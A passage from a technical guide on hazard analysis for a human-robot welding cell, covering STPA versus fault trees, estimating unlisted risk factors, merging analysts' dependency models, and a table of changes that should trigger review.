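*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* covers automatic emergency braking but leaves out fault trees.

Critics of STPA mainly object to its lack of practical guidance, according to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of automated driving. Yang, Di and colleagues propose STPA for automated vehicles but regard finding a suitable control structure as a key challenge. STPA can miss an interaction with someone left out of the control structure, such as a visitor to the welding cell, as easily as a fault tree can.

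Using both methods is sensible given this evidence. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists both among the company's methods and describes STPA as potentially better at finding dangerous interactions. For a dependency model, STPA can supply candidate factors and links, and the tests above can show what those links rule out.

### Factors nobody listed

None of these tests can find a danger that is missing from the model. Gleirscher states that the model covers only identified risks and cannot be used to reason about "absolute safety". For example, if the welding cell's list has no factor for fumes, the model can be free of contradictions even though the operator is exposed to fumes.

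If two analysts list the risk factors separately, comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many factors both have missed. Suppose one analyst finds 20 factors, the other finds 18, and 12 are on both lists. Together they have found 26. If they worked independently and every factor was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 18 / 12 = 30, so about four are still missing. Analysts with similar training tend to overlook the same factors, so the number missing is probably higher.

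When two analysts' models are merged, the framework combines two risk states only if every shared factor is in the same phase in both. If one analyst uses HW for any arm on the bench and the other only for an arm there while the robot is away, the merged model loses the states where the two definitions give HW different phases. Gleirscher and colleagues also don't settle when constraints on separate parts still hold in the combined model. The reviewer should therefore repeat the tests after a merge, even if both parts passed.

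Misuse is another common gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature for the most capable general-purpose AI systems, whose abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and other software. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A robot arm with a fixed program is much easier to analyse, but less so if a general-purpose model plans its movements.

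### When to reopen the model

A dependency can become false without anyone editing the model. Most risk management standards include monitoring and review alongside the other steps, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise expect engineers to develop the risk model and the process model in stages, possibly continuing after a period of operation. A list of triggers makes this easier to carry out:

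| Change | What to check first in the welding cell |
|---|---|
| A second person works in the cell | The exclusion of HRW and HC |
| The robot gets a longer tool or a new path | The list of dangers that RT requires |
| New sensor software | Detection rates, and faults that several detectors share |
| A new task or operating mode | Every link that someone tested only in the old mode |
| A new mitigation | Its side effects, and whether it blocks another response |
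| An incident or near miss that the model forbids | The first constraint that the recorded steps break |

Software updates are easy to overlook because the cell looks the same afterwards. If an update lets the robot start moving towards the bench before the operator has left, the hazard list doesn't change, but HRW occurs more often and there is less time to stop. Whoever approves the update needs to know which links depend on the robot's timing, so the record for each link should include the software version it was checked against.

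After each change, the reviewer can compare the accident paths in the old and new models. New paths need a mitigation or a reason to accept them. A path that has disappeared needs a physical explanation, such as a fence or a slower arm. If the only explanation is a new constraint in the model, the reviewer should look for a counterexample before accepting that constraint.
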